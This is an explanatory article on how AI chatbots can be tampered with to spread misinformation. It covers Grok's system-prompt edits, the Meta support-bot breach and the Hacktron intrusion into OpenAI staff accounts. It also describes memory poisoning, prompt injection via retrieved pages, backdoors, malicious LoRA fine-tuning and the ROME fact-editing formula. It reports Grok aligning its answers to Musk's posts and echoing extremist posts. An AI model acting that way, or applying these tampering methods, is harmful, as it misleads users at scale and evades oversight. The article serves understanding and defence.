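# Compromise of AI chatbot providers and the spread of misinformation

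## How a chatbot's answer is made and where it can be altered

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok are products that answer questions in ordinary language. Each is built around a language model, a program that writes text one word or word fragment at a time. The provider, the company that runs the assistant and is responsible for its answers, adds instructions, search tools, memory, filters and servers. A compromise is an unauthorised change to any of these parts or to material the assistant draws on.

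*Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines misinformation broadly as false or misleading information, regardless of intent. Hackers were putting false stories on other people's websites long before chatbots existed. But a defaced website looks the same to every visitor, and somebody soon complains. A chatbot writes a separate, private answer for each of hundreds of millions of people, who rarely compare answers.

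### One question, from the screen to the answer

Suppose a voter asks a chatbot, "When does voter registration close?" Help Net Security's *OpenAI prepares ChatGPT for the election misinformation wave* quotes OpenAI as saying that people already ask ChatGPT how to register, where to vote and what deadlines apply. Each place has a single correct date, and a voter who is given one a week too late may miss the chance to vote.

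A user types a question into an app or web page, usually while logged in to an account. Someone who steals the account's password can read old conversations and change personal settings, but this harms only that one person and ends when the owner regains control. A malicious change to the app's own code could affect far more people, because the provider ships that code to everybody. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a change made on March 26, 2026 to Claude Code, the company's programming assistant. The new code was meant to discard old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away, but a bug discarded it again on every later turn, and the assistant became forgetful. The change had passed several human and automated code reviews and the usual tests, and Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. The bug was an accident, but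 it gives a rough idea of how long a malicious change might survive if it passed the same reviews.

Before the question reaches the model, the provider's software puts the system prompt in front of it. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that apply to every conversation and that users normally cannot see. Adding one sentence to it can change the answers all users get until that sentence is removed. xAI blamed an unauthorised edit to the system prompt for the off-topic political answers Grok gave in May 2025. The people who make a small edit can also miss its effects. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt to make answers shorter, after weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. A broader set of tests, run after users complained, showed a 3% drop in scores on one test, and the company removed the line on April 20.

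Many assistants also add saved memory, a list of facts and preferences kept from earlier conversations. Microsoft (2026) examined 60 days of links in email traffic and found about 50 different attempts, by 31 companies, to plant entries there. The companies usually used a "Summarize with AI" button, which opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft counted only attempts and says their success varied by assistant and over time, so the number of people who now have such an entry is unknown. Each successful attempt affects one user and lasts until that user deletes the entry, which could take a long time because the entry may be unrelated to the conversation it later influences. In a separate post on memory security, Microsoft points out that without memory an attacker has to succeed within a single prompt, while with memory the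 attack can take effect later, when users are less alert and investigators have more difficulty tracing it. For example, an entry naming some website as the best source on elections could sit unused until the user asks about registering to vote.

Election deadlines differ by state and change between elections, so a careful assistant looks them up through retrieval, which means fetching web pages or documents during the conversation and writing the answer from them. OpenAI (2024) reported that it worked with the association of the states' chief election officials that year to direct ChatGPT users with questions about voting in the US to CanIVote.org. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes a closer arrangement, in which a supplier, Democracy Works, provides registration rules and deadlines directly to ChatGPT. Its data covers races from federal to school board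 level, and it checks the data with state and local officials, which should make ordinary mistakes rarer. However, the design suggests that a person able to alter one table at this supplier could give a wrong date to every ChatGPT user asking about a given state until somebody corrected the table, although no such case has been reported. An attacker using the open web doesn't need to break in to anything, since anyone can publish a page that the assistant might retrieve. The page may contain a wrong date or a prompt injection, which is text that the model follows as an instruction although it came from no authorised source. Either one reaches the people whose questions bring up that page, for as long as the assistant keeps retrieving it.

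The system prompt, the memories, the retrieved text and the question then go into the model together. The model's response to them depends on its weights, which are numbers learned in training. An attacker might alter the stored weights, or plant text in the training material beforehand (data poisoning). Either could create a backdoor, altered behaviour that appears only when a chosen phrase or topic is present. An attack on the weights has the widest reach, because the same weights may serve several of the provider's products and those of other companies, and the change lasts until the provider replaces the model. It would be a clumsy way to give users a wrong registration deadline, though, because the altered weights would have to override the correct date if retrieval had just supplied it.

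The model's output is a set of probabilities for the next word, and serving software picks one. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of three faults in this serving layer. The first sent requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for a different purpose. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests on August 5, 2025 and 16% in the worst hour of August 31. The rate varied by host, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's. The second fault occasionally gave high probability to words that did not belong, so Thai characters could appear in an English answer. The third sometimes dropped the most probable word, and the same request could work once and fail the next time. Users began complaining in early August, Anthropic opened an investigation late in the month, and the last routing fix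 went out on September 18. If an outside company (an inference provider) runs the model, its staff and anyone who breaks into its systems can also reach this layer.

These faults are a limited guide to sabotage because they made answers worse more or less at random. Someone who wanted a chatbot to give one particular false date would need to make a much more precise change, which might draw fewer complaints because everything else would still work.

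Finally, output filters check the text, and the provider's servers deliver it to the screen. An attacker who controlled a filter could make it block answers containing the correct date, so voters would get a refusal. Delivery is vulnerable to older attacks. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a survey of web security around language models, discusses cross-site scripting (running an attacker's code inside a trusted web page) and interception of traffic between user and server. A rogue browser extension could also rewrite the date on one person's screen, while the provider's records would still show the correct answer.

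### Why misinformation is an integrity problem

Computer security usually describes harms as losses of confidentiality, integrity or availability. *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (Ross and Swanson, 2004) bases the US government's scheme on these three terms. Confidentiality means keeping information from people with no right to it. Integrity means "guarding against improper information modification or destruction", a statutory definition that NIST, the US standards institute, adopted in the standard. A loss of availability, according to the standard as quoted by InterPARES Trust, is a disruption of access to information or of its use.

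Confidentiality fails if an intruder copies the voter's chat history, and availability fails if the assistant is down on the last day of registration. Integrity fails if the assistant gives the wrong date because someone changed the system prompt, even though no data is missing and every server is running normally. Copying chats and changing the prompt can both begin with a stolen staff password, for instance, but changing the prompt requires permission to write, not just to read. Reports that an intruder "gained access" often don't specify which permission the intruder had.

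Most breaches that companies report concern confidentiality. This must be partly because disclosure laws developed around personal data. The form Meta used to report an Instagram breach in June 2026, published in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), has fields for information acquired and identity-theft protection but none for information altered. A provider that found a false line in its system prompt, but no customer data affected, would have nothing to enter. So the fact that public records contain few integrity breaches is weak evidence that such breaches are rare.

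Security catalogues have a related gap. Singh and colleagues matched the ten leading risks for language models, as listed by the web-security project OWASP, to a standard index of software weaknesses. Misinformation was the only risk they left unmatched, because they considered it a product of what models generate and not of a classical software flaw. Security catalogues therefore list the cause of a tampered answer under headings such as prompt injection or supply chain, and its effect separately under misinformation.

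### Who might do it, and where they start

An outside criminal starts with an account, a chat window and the open web, like any customer. They can buy stolen passwords or trick staff into revealing theirs, but each step further into the provider's systems takes work. Outsiders need not be criminals in the usual sense. The companies Microsoft caught planting memories in chatbots were all real businesses seeking better placement in the chatbots' answers.

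A state service has the same starting point but far more money and patience, and sometimes the legal power to compel a company or its staff. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement. The user uploaded status reports on influence work that appeared to involve at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. Those people were using chatbots and had not broken into one, so the report is evidence of their interest and budget but does not show whether they could alter an assistant.

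Employees already have some access to the provider's systems, and how much depends on their job. An engineer who can edit the system prompt, for example, already has access that an outsider would find hard to get. A supplier of data, software or computing has a channel into the provider that the provider trusts and may check only lightly.

The newest entry on the list is the autonomous AI agent, a model that carries out tasks using its own tools and permissions. It might misuse the access its operator gave it on its own, or an outsider might steer it and so gain an insider's permissions. Singh and colleagues warn that agents may carry out hostile instructions embedded in web content without recognising them as hostile. In *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026), a Reuters report in Khaleej Times, Engin Kirda of Northeastern University says that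 scammers used to target people and now target agents.

### Error, propaganda and chosen slant

A wrong registration date in a chatbot's answer is probably just a mistake most of the time. States United's *AI and Elections* tested ChatGPT and Google AI on common voter questions before the 2026 midterms and found incomplete and inconsistent responses, although accuracy was improving. Models misread pages, mix up states and repeat last year's rules. Anthropic's bugs were also mistakes, made by people who were authorized to change the system. These errors make tampering harder to detect, because a tampered answer can look like an ordinary mistake.

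Using a chatbot to write propaganda is different again. OpenAI's threat report describes accounts linked to Rybar, a network of Russian origin, that used ChatGPT to translate articles and produce batches of comments for X and Telegram. The assistant itself was unaltered, and another voter asking about registration at the same moment would have got the usual answer. The propagandist also still had to find an audience. OpenAI noticed that some posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, and it credits the popularity of the posting accounts more than the use of AI. A compromised assistant comes with its audience attached, which is why the modest results of AI-written propaganda tell us little about what a compromise would do. Wei and colleagues likewise separate the language model as attacker's tool from the language model as victim, and they find much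 less research on the victim side. (Their victims are mainly automated fact-checking systems, so the gap for consumer assistants may be wider still.)

Providers can also slant a chatbot's answers deliberately. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini are all trained to avoid political questions that could expose biases. When a Los Angeles voter photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for, it refused at first. When she asked for well-regarded progressive groups and strategic options, it linked to voter guides. Anthropic chose that policy, whether it is wise or timid. A provider could equally decide to favour one party, which would be serious but not a compromise, since the test is who authorised the change, not its content. Authorisation can be unclear, however. An employee may have the technical permission to edit a system prompt but not the company's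 permission to make a particular edit, and an outsider cannot tell that case from a policy the company would rather disown.

### One conversation or everyone's: the Meta case

In March 2026 Meta introduced a support chatbot for people locked out of their accounts. Attackers asked it to send password-reset links for other people's Instagram accounts to their own email addresses, and it did. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) adds that they reportedly used a VPN, software that disguises a user's location, to appear to be near the accounts' owners. The accounts they took included the dormant Obama White House page and those of the retailer Sephora and a senior US Space Force official. According to the Maine filing, the breach began on April 17, was discovered on May 31 and affected 20,225 people. Telegram users had reportedly been discussing the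 flaw since March.

Accounts of the cause conflict. Experts who spoke to Reuters called it prompt injection, but Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, maintains that the tool "worked properly" and that a separate code path, because of a bug, failed to compare the new address with the one on file. If Meta is right, a plain request was enough, and the attackers hardly needed to trick the model. Both versions fit what Brian Westnedge of the security firm Red Sift told Reuters: "The model was given privileged actions without privileged access controls." The early reports also said that two-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login, did not help, but Meta's letter says that attackers could log in only where the owner had not switched it on. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) says the same.

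The attackers needed a separate request for each takeover, so 20,225 accounts over 44 days comes to about 460 a day. That figure is probably high, because Meta described its Nebraska count as an upper bound in its letter. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that the attackers changed what the chatbot told anyone else. An attacker who edits a system prompt, by contrast, only has to do so once, and the number of people misled grows with the assistant's traffic.

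The attackers used one conversation to take over the Obama White House account, which let them reach its followers. The account then posted an AI-generated image falsely claiming that the White House was under Shiite control. Meta's letter lists the kinds of personal data an intruder could have read but does not mention anything an intruder posted.

The table below compares the stages. Documented events, several of them accidents, support the entries for accounts, app code, system prompts, memory and serving software. The entries for data feeds, filters and delivery are inferences from how the parts fit together.

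| Stage | Access needed | Reach | Persistence | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's account | The user's password, or a support channel that will reset it | One person | Until the owner regains control | The owner may notice a lockout or changed settings |
| App code | Permission to release code | Everyone on that version | Until the next fix; about two weeks in Anthropic's accidental case | Provider can trace it in the change history; users see only odd behaviour |
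| System prompt | Permission to edit it | Everyone using that product | Until someone reverts it | Users normally cannot see it; staff can, if they look |
| Saved memory | One click by the user, or a document the assistant reads | One person | Until the user deletes the entry | Often listed in settings, where few people check |
| Retrieved web page | Ability to publish a page | People whose questions bring it up | While the page keeps appearing in results | The page is public, and the answer may link to it |
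| Supplier's data feed | Write access at the supplier | Everyone asking about that place or topic | Until the supplier corrects it | Comparison with an official source exposes it |
| Weights | Write access to the stored file, or text placed in training material | Everyone on that model, including through other companies' products | Until the provider replaces the model | Very low, especially with a backdoor |
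| Serving software | Permission to release code at the provider or host | The share of requests that passes through the affected servers | Weeks in Anthropic's accidental case | Resembles random variation in quality |
| Output filter | Permission to edit its rules | Everyone whose answers pass through it | Until someone restores the rules | Users notice refusals, though not the reason for them |
| Delivery | Control of a device, a network connection or the provider's web page | From one device to all web users | Until someone removes the interference | Provider's records show the correct answer; a second device may too |

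## Staff accounts, insiders and the hidden instructions

On Saturday, July 25, 2026, three security researchers took over the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and used one of them to propose a change to the company's internal code. They work for Hacktron, a small firm in India, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). They wanted to prove that it could be done, and they reported it to OpenAI the same day. Their own account, *Hacking OpenAI* (2026), by rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, includes a timeline of the day. (The names are the online handles of Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini.)

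### From a help forum to internal code

OpenAI's community forum, where users and staff discuss its products, runs on software from another company, Discourse, which also hosts the forum. On July 23 the researchers began to study how the forum handled uploaded pictures, and they found a memory error in one component. ENTER.CO's *Hackeo a OpenAI* explains that the component's developers had corrected the error the year before but had not labelled this as a security fix, which may be why an uncorrected version remained in circulation. The error let the researchers run their own commands on the forum's server.

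People can log in to the forum with their OpenAI account through single sign-on, which lets one login work for several services. A mistake in OpenAI's setup let the researchers get from the forum into its users' accounts on ChatGPT and on Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. Until OpenAI fixed the mistake, anyone who logged in to the forum could have lost control of their account, rootxharsh and colleagues write. Many people also connect ChatGPT and Codex to their email, to the workplace chat service Slack or to GitHub, where companies store code, so an attacker who takes over one account can reach several others.

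One of the employees had connected Codex to OpenAI's GitHub. The researchers used this connection to open a pull request (a proposed code change that colleagues can accept or reject) in the company's main internal repository. They say they read no sensitive code and then stopped. ENTER.CO points out that no one has documented a theft of code. CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (2026) mentions only one employee's account, while Hacktron mentions several, probably because only one led to the code.

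All this took less than 72 hours. The researchers had control of the forum by about 06:00 UTC on July 25 and sent OpenAI a first report between 08:00 and 10:00. They entered the staff accounts and opened the pull request between 13:30 and 15:30. OpenAI confirmed a fix at 22:49, roughly 14 hours after the first report. That is fast for a Saturday, but the researchers could still get into staff accounts at least three and a half hours after reporting the problem, and an intruder who didn't report it would have kept that access until somebody else noticed.

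The researchers used Anthropic's Claude to work out the attack on the forum. They said an older model, Opus 4.8, "struggled across several sessions to produce a working exploit", according to NDTV Profit's *Researchers Used Anthropic's Claude To Hack Into OpenAI*. Anthropic then released Opus 5, which produced one in about three hours, according to Mediafax's *Război între AI-uri*. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools* reports that the researchers carried out the remaining steps by hand, so the AI did not get from the forum to the code repository on its own. They also had a version of Claude that Anthropic offers to vetted security professionals, and an ordinary criminal might have got less help. The wider project, which also found flaws affecting Slack, Zoom and Meta, took three people two months and cost under $3,000 in AI usage.

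On September 1 OpenAI paid the researchers a $6,500 bounty. Several news reports describe the hack as part of OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. But OpenAI said that the programme explicitly excluded testing of the forum, and that the money was for the flaw on OpenAI's side, not for what the researchers did to Discourse. The attack began on the forum, which a researcher following the programme's rules would not have tested. OpenAI also thanked the researchers publicly and said it had fixed the flaws. Citing The Wall Street Journal, Rai reports in *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems* that the company carried out an internal security review.

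The researchers did not show that they could change what ChatGPT tells people. A pull request is only a proposal. For a change to reach users, somebody would normally have to approve it, it would have to pass automated tests, and OpenAI would have to release it. It is also not public whether that repository holds the instructions that shape ChatGPT's answers. These steps are real obstacles, but a harmful change could still get through them. Anthropic's forgetful version of Claude Code passed several reviews, and the people who wrote it were not trying to hide anything. The Hacktron pull request was number 1,186,742. GitHub numbers proposals and problem reports in a single sequence, so OpenAI's staff and their software have opened more than a million of them, and the presence of one more would not look odd. An intruder with access to an employee's email and chat could also pose as that employee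 if a reviewer asked questions.

### Earlier attempts on OpenAI's staff

In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and obtained details about its technology, according to a New York Times report cited by Fortune (2024). According to Digital Trends, the intruder accessed an online forum where employees discussed upcoming technologies, but not the systems that held the models' code and users' data. OpenAI believed the intruder was one person with no ties to a foreign power. It told its employees and board in April 2023 but did not tell the FBI or the public, who learned of the breach from the Times about 15 months later.

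This was a confidentiality breach, and there is no sign that the intruder changed anything. OpenAI considered an announcement unnecessary because nobody had stolen user or partner data. That test, like the breach forms, does not cover changes an intruder makes.

State-linked groups have also tried. *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees* (Fiegerman, 2024) reports that a suspected China-based group posed as a ChatGPT user and sent customer support emails to OpenAI staff. OpenAI calls the group SweetSpecter and says its malware could have taken screenshots, copied files and run commands on an employee's computer. The company's existing controls stopped the emails before they reached corporate inboxes. This kind of phishing needs to fool only one employee, and the Hacktron test suggests that an attacker may not need to fool anyone.

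### Why the system prompt is the cheapest thing to change

An intruder or employee with permission to make changes can make a chatbot favour one side of an argument more easily by editing its system prompt than by altering the model's weights. The edit can be a single sentence of plain text, and it takes effect as soon as the provider's servers load it. Altering the weights takes training examples, computing time and some skill, and the provider then has to put the new model into service.

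Providers like system prompts for the same reasons. If an assistant says something embarrassing in the evening, staff can add a line telling it not to, and it will probably have stopped by morning. This convenience encourages a company to let many people make edits and to treat each edit as minor, since a prompt looks more like a memo than like software.

The method has drawbacks for a saboteur. A model's response to an added instruction also depends on the rest of the conversation and on its training, so the instruction doesn't run as predictably as computer code. The model may overapply it, follow it only partly, or apply it where it makes no sense. Users can sometimes get a model to repeat its instructions, and once the provider's staff find the added line, they can quickly delete it.

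All of this has happened to Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI. People can talk to Grok in private, but they can also tag it in a post on X, the social network Musk owns, and get a public reply. People therefore tend to notice bad answers in these replies within hours.

### February 2025: an instruction about sources

In February 2025, users asked the new Grok 3 model who spread the most misinformation on X. Using a setting that displayed the model's reasoning before its answer, they saw that its system prompt contained an instruction to ignore all sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. People posted screenshots on February 23.

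The instruction was for Grok to leave out one kind of evidence, not to say anything false. An answer written that way can mislead even if every source it cites is real and every sentence is accurate, so checking the links would not reveal the problem. People discovered the change from Grok's visible reasoning, not from its answers.

Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder who then led its engineering, replied on X that an employee had made the change without asking anyone, thinking it would help. He said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture, that Musk was not involved, and that the company removed the line as soon as users pointed it out. xAI did not say when the line was added. Grok 3 came out on February 17, so the instruction was probably in place for that model's users for no more than about six days.

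Babuschkin promised no new controls. He argued that the system was working as it should, because xAI did not try to hide its prompts and so users could catch the problem. This is a fair defence of openness but a weak defence of the company's procedures, since by his own account one employee could change Grok's public answers about the company's owner without a colleague's approval.

### May 2025: the "unauthorized modification"

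On May 14, less than twelve weeks later, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to questions about other things, such as baseball salaries and the renaming of a streaming service. The phrase refers to the claim that there is a campaign to exterminate white South Africans, especially white farmers. There is no good evidence for this claim. Musk, who grew up in South Africa, had promoted similar claims on X.

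Users noticed during the day because the replies were so strange. By the evening Grok had mostly stopped giving them, and many had disappeared. The next day xAI posted that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the version of Grok that replies to posts on X. The company said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated its policy, and that somebody had got around its existing review process for prompt changes. It did not name the person, describe their job or publish the wording of the change.

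The edit failed as propaganda. It made Grok bring up South Africa with people who had asked about baseball, and some of the replies treated the claim sceptically or called it disputed. A few even said that Grok's creators had instructed it to raise the subject. The edit probably made more people suspicious of Grok than it persuaded about South Africa. But people noticed it within a day because Grok raised the subject in unrelated conversations. If the edit had changed only Grok's answers to questions about South Africa, most of the people asking would have had no reason to suspect a new instruction.

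xAI promised three remedies. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, so that the public could see and comment on every change. It would add checks so that employees could not alter the prompt without review. And it would set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock and respond to problems that automated systems missed.

Soon afterwards, Grok generated a reply to a user that expressed scepticism about the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust. When challenged, it generated an explanation that blamed the unauthorised change of May 14. This explanation is very weak evidence of the cause, because a language model has no access to the provider's records of who edited what, and xAI's statement had by then spread widely on X, where Grok could draw on it.

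### July 2025: the antisemitic posts

On July 4, 2025, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. Two days later, the published prompt contained a new line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. On July 8, Grok praised Adolf Hitler in public replies, called itself "MechaHitler" and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were prone to anti-white hatred. X users spread the posts, and the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, condemned them. xAI deleted many of the posts, removed the line about political incorrectness and stopped Grok from replying in text on X.

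When xAI apologised on July 12, it attributed Grok's behaviour to an update to other code, rather than to the new line that most people had assumed was the cause. It said the update, at about 11 p.m. on July 7, had added a set of old, discarded instructions to the ones the reply bot was meant to receive. These told Grok, among other things, that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, and that it should reflect the tone of the post it was answering. If the post was extremist, the reply became extremist too. xAI said it had found the responsible lines by removing instructions and comparing the results. The update was live for 16 hours, until the company switched the bot off on the afternoon of July 8.

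If xAI's explanation is right, the July incident was an accident and nobody tampered with Grok. The explanation is somewhat credible because it is specific and fits the way Grok picked up the views of the people it was talking to. Musk had also said on July 9 that Grok was too compliant and too eager to please. However, nobody outside the company could repeat the experiment on the same system, and the explanation draws attention away from a line that xAI had deliberately added two days before the incident. That line and the cause xAI identified could both have contributed.

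xAI's remedies were mostly technical. The company said it had removed the old code and restructured the system, and it promised to publish the new prompt. On July 8 it had already said it was acting to block hate speech before Grok posted it.

### Whether xAI kept its promises

xAI did begin publishing the prompts. It opened the GitHub repository in May, and in July outsiders could see the line about political incorrectness appear and then vanish. But if xAI's account of July is correct, the published prompt was not everything the bot was reading, because the old instructions came in through other code. Publication helps only if the published text is the text in use, and readers of a repository cannot check that for themselves.

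It is harder to tell whether xAI's review of prompt changes improved. The July update changed code, and xAI did not say who had reviewed it or what they had looked for. xAI may have kept its promise and still missed the problem, because a rule that two people must read every edit to the prompt would not necessarily catch an edit somewhere else that brings back an old prompt.

The monitoring team, which was supposed to catch what automated systems missed, has the fewest visible results. xAI says staff saw the bad replies in the morning in July and started to investigate, but the bot continued until after three in the afternoon. By then, screenshots had spread well beyond X. The May edit was made at a similar time of night to the July change and also lasted until about the following afternoon. With only two cases to compare, there is no sign that xAI had become faster at fixing such problems.

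Later episodes involved no secret edit, as far as anyone knows. Also in July, the programmer Simon Willison asked the new Grok 4 which side it supported in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and watched it search X for Musk's posts on the subject before answering. He found nothing in the system prompt telling it to do this. xAI later explained that the model, when asked for its opinion, reasoned that it should find out what xAI or Musk had said, to align itself with the company. The company added a line telling Grok to rely on its own analysis. In November 2025, Grok ranked Musk above famous athletes and thinkers in a series of flattering replies. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning that users had manipulated it with leading questions.

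In Grok's most prominent scandal of early 2026, users got it to make sexualised pictures of real people, including children, and xAI restricted its image tools in response. The problem was what the company allowed, not a secret change. In April 2026, a prompt edit telling Claude Code to keep its answers short had unexpected results, but Anthropic had approved it. Outsiders cannot tell from company announcements whether anyone tampered with a large assistant's prompt in 2026 without being caught. The tampering in February and May 2025 came out because users could see it, not because xAI found it first.

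### What "unauthorized" can mean

xAI's word for the May change carries a lot of weight. If an employee acted against the company's wishes, the edit was a compromise. If Musk or another executive ordered it, the word was false.

The case for a rogue employee is fairly good. xAI admitted that somebody had got around its review process, which was embarrassing so soon after a similar incident. The edit was crude and did xAI obvious harm. An owner who wants a different prompt can have the change approved, so he has no need to get around the review process. Musk also did not seem to feel any need for secrecy about changing Grok. In June 2025 he complained in public that Grok was parroting legacy media on political violence, and said he was working on it. In July Grok's answer to a user was that misinformation was the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised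 to fix it in the morning, and the next day Grok's answer was low birth rates.

But the same episodes also support the other reading, because they show an owner who takes a close interest in particular answers and gets them changed within a day. The February edit protected Musk and Trump from criticism, and the May edit pushed a subject that Musk often raised himself. Both times xAI investigated itself and did not name the person responsible. An employee could also have acted alone to please Musk. The edit would then have been formally unauthorised, but Musk's opinions would still explain its content. Babuschkin said that the person who made the February change thought it would help, which fits this explanation quite well.

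In September 2025, The New York Times examined the authorised changes by putting a set of political questions to Grok under different versions of the published prompts. It found that by July 11, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues. A few lines that the company approved and published had shifted Grok's politics across many subjects, whereas the unauthorised line in May mainly produced non sequiturs about South Africa. The difference may reflect skill as well as permission, since people who are allowed to edit a prompt can test their wording and try again, while somebody acting in secret may get only one attempt.

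xAI's statement also does not rule out that an outsider used a stolen login to edit Grok's prompt at three in the morning. The Hacktron researchers opened their pull request through an employee's account, so OpenAI's records would presumably have shown that employee's name. xAI's records might have looked the same after an edit by an outsider. Nothing suggests this happened, but an account name in a log does not prove who used the account. xAI would need to compare it with the device and location of the login, and with what the employee said. xAI has not said publicly whether it did so.

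Grok's reply on May 14 was equally misleading whoever had ordered the edit behind it, but who ordered it affects what a person who read the reply should do next. After a rogue edit that the company has reversed, a user who believes the company has tightened its controls can reasonably go on using the assistant. If the owner ordered the edit, tighter controls will not help, because the owner's next order will pass through them. The user then has to treat the assistant like a newspaper with a known proprietor, and either allow for the slant or go elsewhere. This is harder when the provider insists that there is no slant.

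The security team's work would depend on who was behind the change. If it was a rogue employee, the team can withdraw that person's access, look for other edits they made and require a second person's approval for changes. If an intruder used a stolen account, the team also has to find out how the intruder got in and what else the login could reach. If the order came from the top of the company, the systems would record a properly approved change by someone entitled to make it and raise no alarm, so the team would have nothing to investigate. The team also ultimately reports to the person who gave the order.

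## Tampering with the model's weights

Altered weights are harder to spot than an unauthorised line in a system prompt. They are billions of numbers, and nobody can tell by looking at them that a model has started to favour one party or misstate a historical fact. No major provider has publicly reported that anyone tampered with its weights, so the evidence comes mostly from experiments on models that anyone can download.

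### Stealing a model and altering one

Most published work on protecting weights is about theft. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the US research organisation RAND (2024), explains that weights are worth stealing because training a model costs far more than running it. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost 78 million dollars, while running a finished model costs less than half a cent for about 750 words. A thief can study the copy, strip out its safeguards or run it behind an imitation of the provider's website, where visitors would read whatever the thief wanted. The real assistant would still give the same answers, because the provider's own file would not have changed.

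To mislead the provider's users by changing the model's weights, an attacker needs write access to the file that the provider's servers load. Stealing a copy of the weights can still help, because the attacker can use it to prepare a change slowly, test it on thousands of questions, and return to the provider's servers only to install it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) call this a model swap attack in *AI Integrity*, a policy report on secret changes to AI systems, and worry about it more than other direct changes to weights.

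If a developer has published a model's weights, an attacker can download the model without stealing anything, alter it and upload the result under a convincing name. This affects only the people and companies who choose the altered version, and those companies' customers. An attacker is therefore unlikely to reach ChatGPT's users this way, but could plausibly reach the customers of a small company that builds its chatbot on free models.

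### Further training on slanted answers

The simplest way to alter a model is to train it further. In fine-tuning, a program shows the model example questions with the desired answers and, after each batch, adjusts the weights slightly to make those answers more probable. Providers fine-tune models to be helpful and polite. An attacker can use the same software to train a model on slanted answers.

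Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior without changing the original weights file. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves each original weight matrix $W$ unchanged and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$. The software adds their product to $W$, so the model runs on $W + BA$. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million weights. If $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows, they hold 65,536 numbers in total, or about 0.4% as many. These can be stored in a small separate file, so checking only the main file would not reveal the change.

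*Attacking LLMs and AI Agents* (Guo, Tang and Huang, 2025) describes attackers who download a popular model, retrain it with LoRA and republish it. The paper's sample attack data pairs "What is the capital of Australia?" with Tokyo, and a request for investment advice with a link to a gambling site. Guo, Tang and Huang say they first noticed the practice in underground markets, where people were distributing models altered to send traffic to gambling websites. They call it increasingly common but give no count. But Banerjee and Aarne leave criminals off their list of likely attackers because tampering pays much less than ransomware or selling stolen weights. Both accounts may be right, since Banerjee and Aarne are writing about the most advanced models, and retraining a free one costs little.

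Fine-tuning is well suited to changing a model's general attitude but clumsy for changing one fact. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of plain fine-tuning on one layer of GPT-J, an openly published model. The fine-tuning planted the false fact every time, but the model then also preferred the false answer on nearly 90% of prompts about related subjects. An attacker can reduce this damage by mixing ordinary examples into the training data. A broad political slant appears whenever somebody asks about politics, and Banerjee and Aarne consider it the easiest kind of tampering to detect for that reason.

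### Editing one stored fact

Meng and colleagues wanted to know where a language model stores a fact such as the location of the Space Needle. They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on 1,000 factual statements in three ways. First they ran it normally. Then they scrambled its internal representation of the subject, which lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Finally, they kept the scrambling but restored the model's internal state at a single point. Restoring it in layer 15, at the last word of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half the loss.

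They concluded that certain modules in the middle layers work like a lookup table. A list of numbers representing the subject (the key) goes in, and a list representing what the model associates with that subject (the value) comes out. A matrix of weights turns one into the other. To plant a false fact, one has to change the matrix so that one key returns a new value and the other keys return what they did before. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, does this with one formula:

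$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $W$ is the matrix before the edit, and $\hat{W}$ is the matrix after it.
- $k_*$ is the subject's key, which the method finds by averaging the model's internal numbers over several short texts that end with the subject's name.
- $v_*$ is the new value. The method searches for a list of numbers that makes the model give the false answer without changing its general idea of what the subject is.
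- $C$ equals $KK^T$, where the columns of $K$ are keys already in use. It records how these keys overlap, and Meng and colleagues estimate it from Wikipedia text. $C^{-1}$ is its inverse.
- $T$ means transpose, which here turns a column of numbers into a row.
- $\Lambda$ (lambda) is the difference between the value wanted and the value the matrix now returns, scaled so that $\hat{W}k_*$ comes out as exactly $v_*$.

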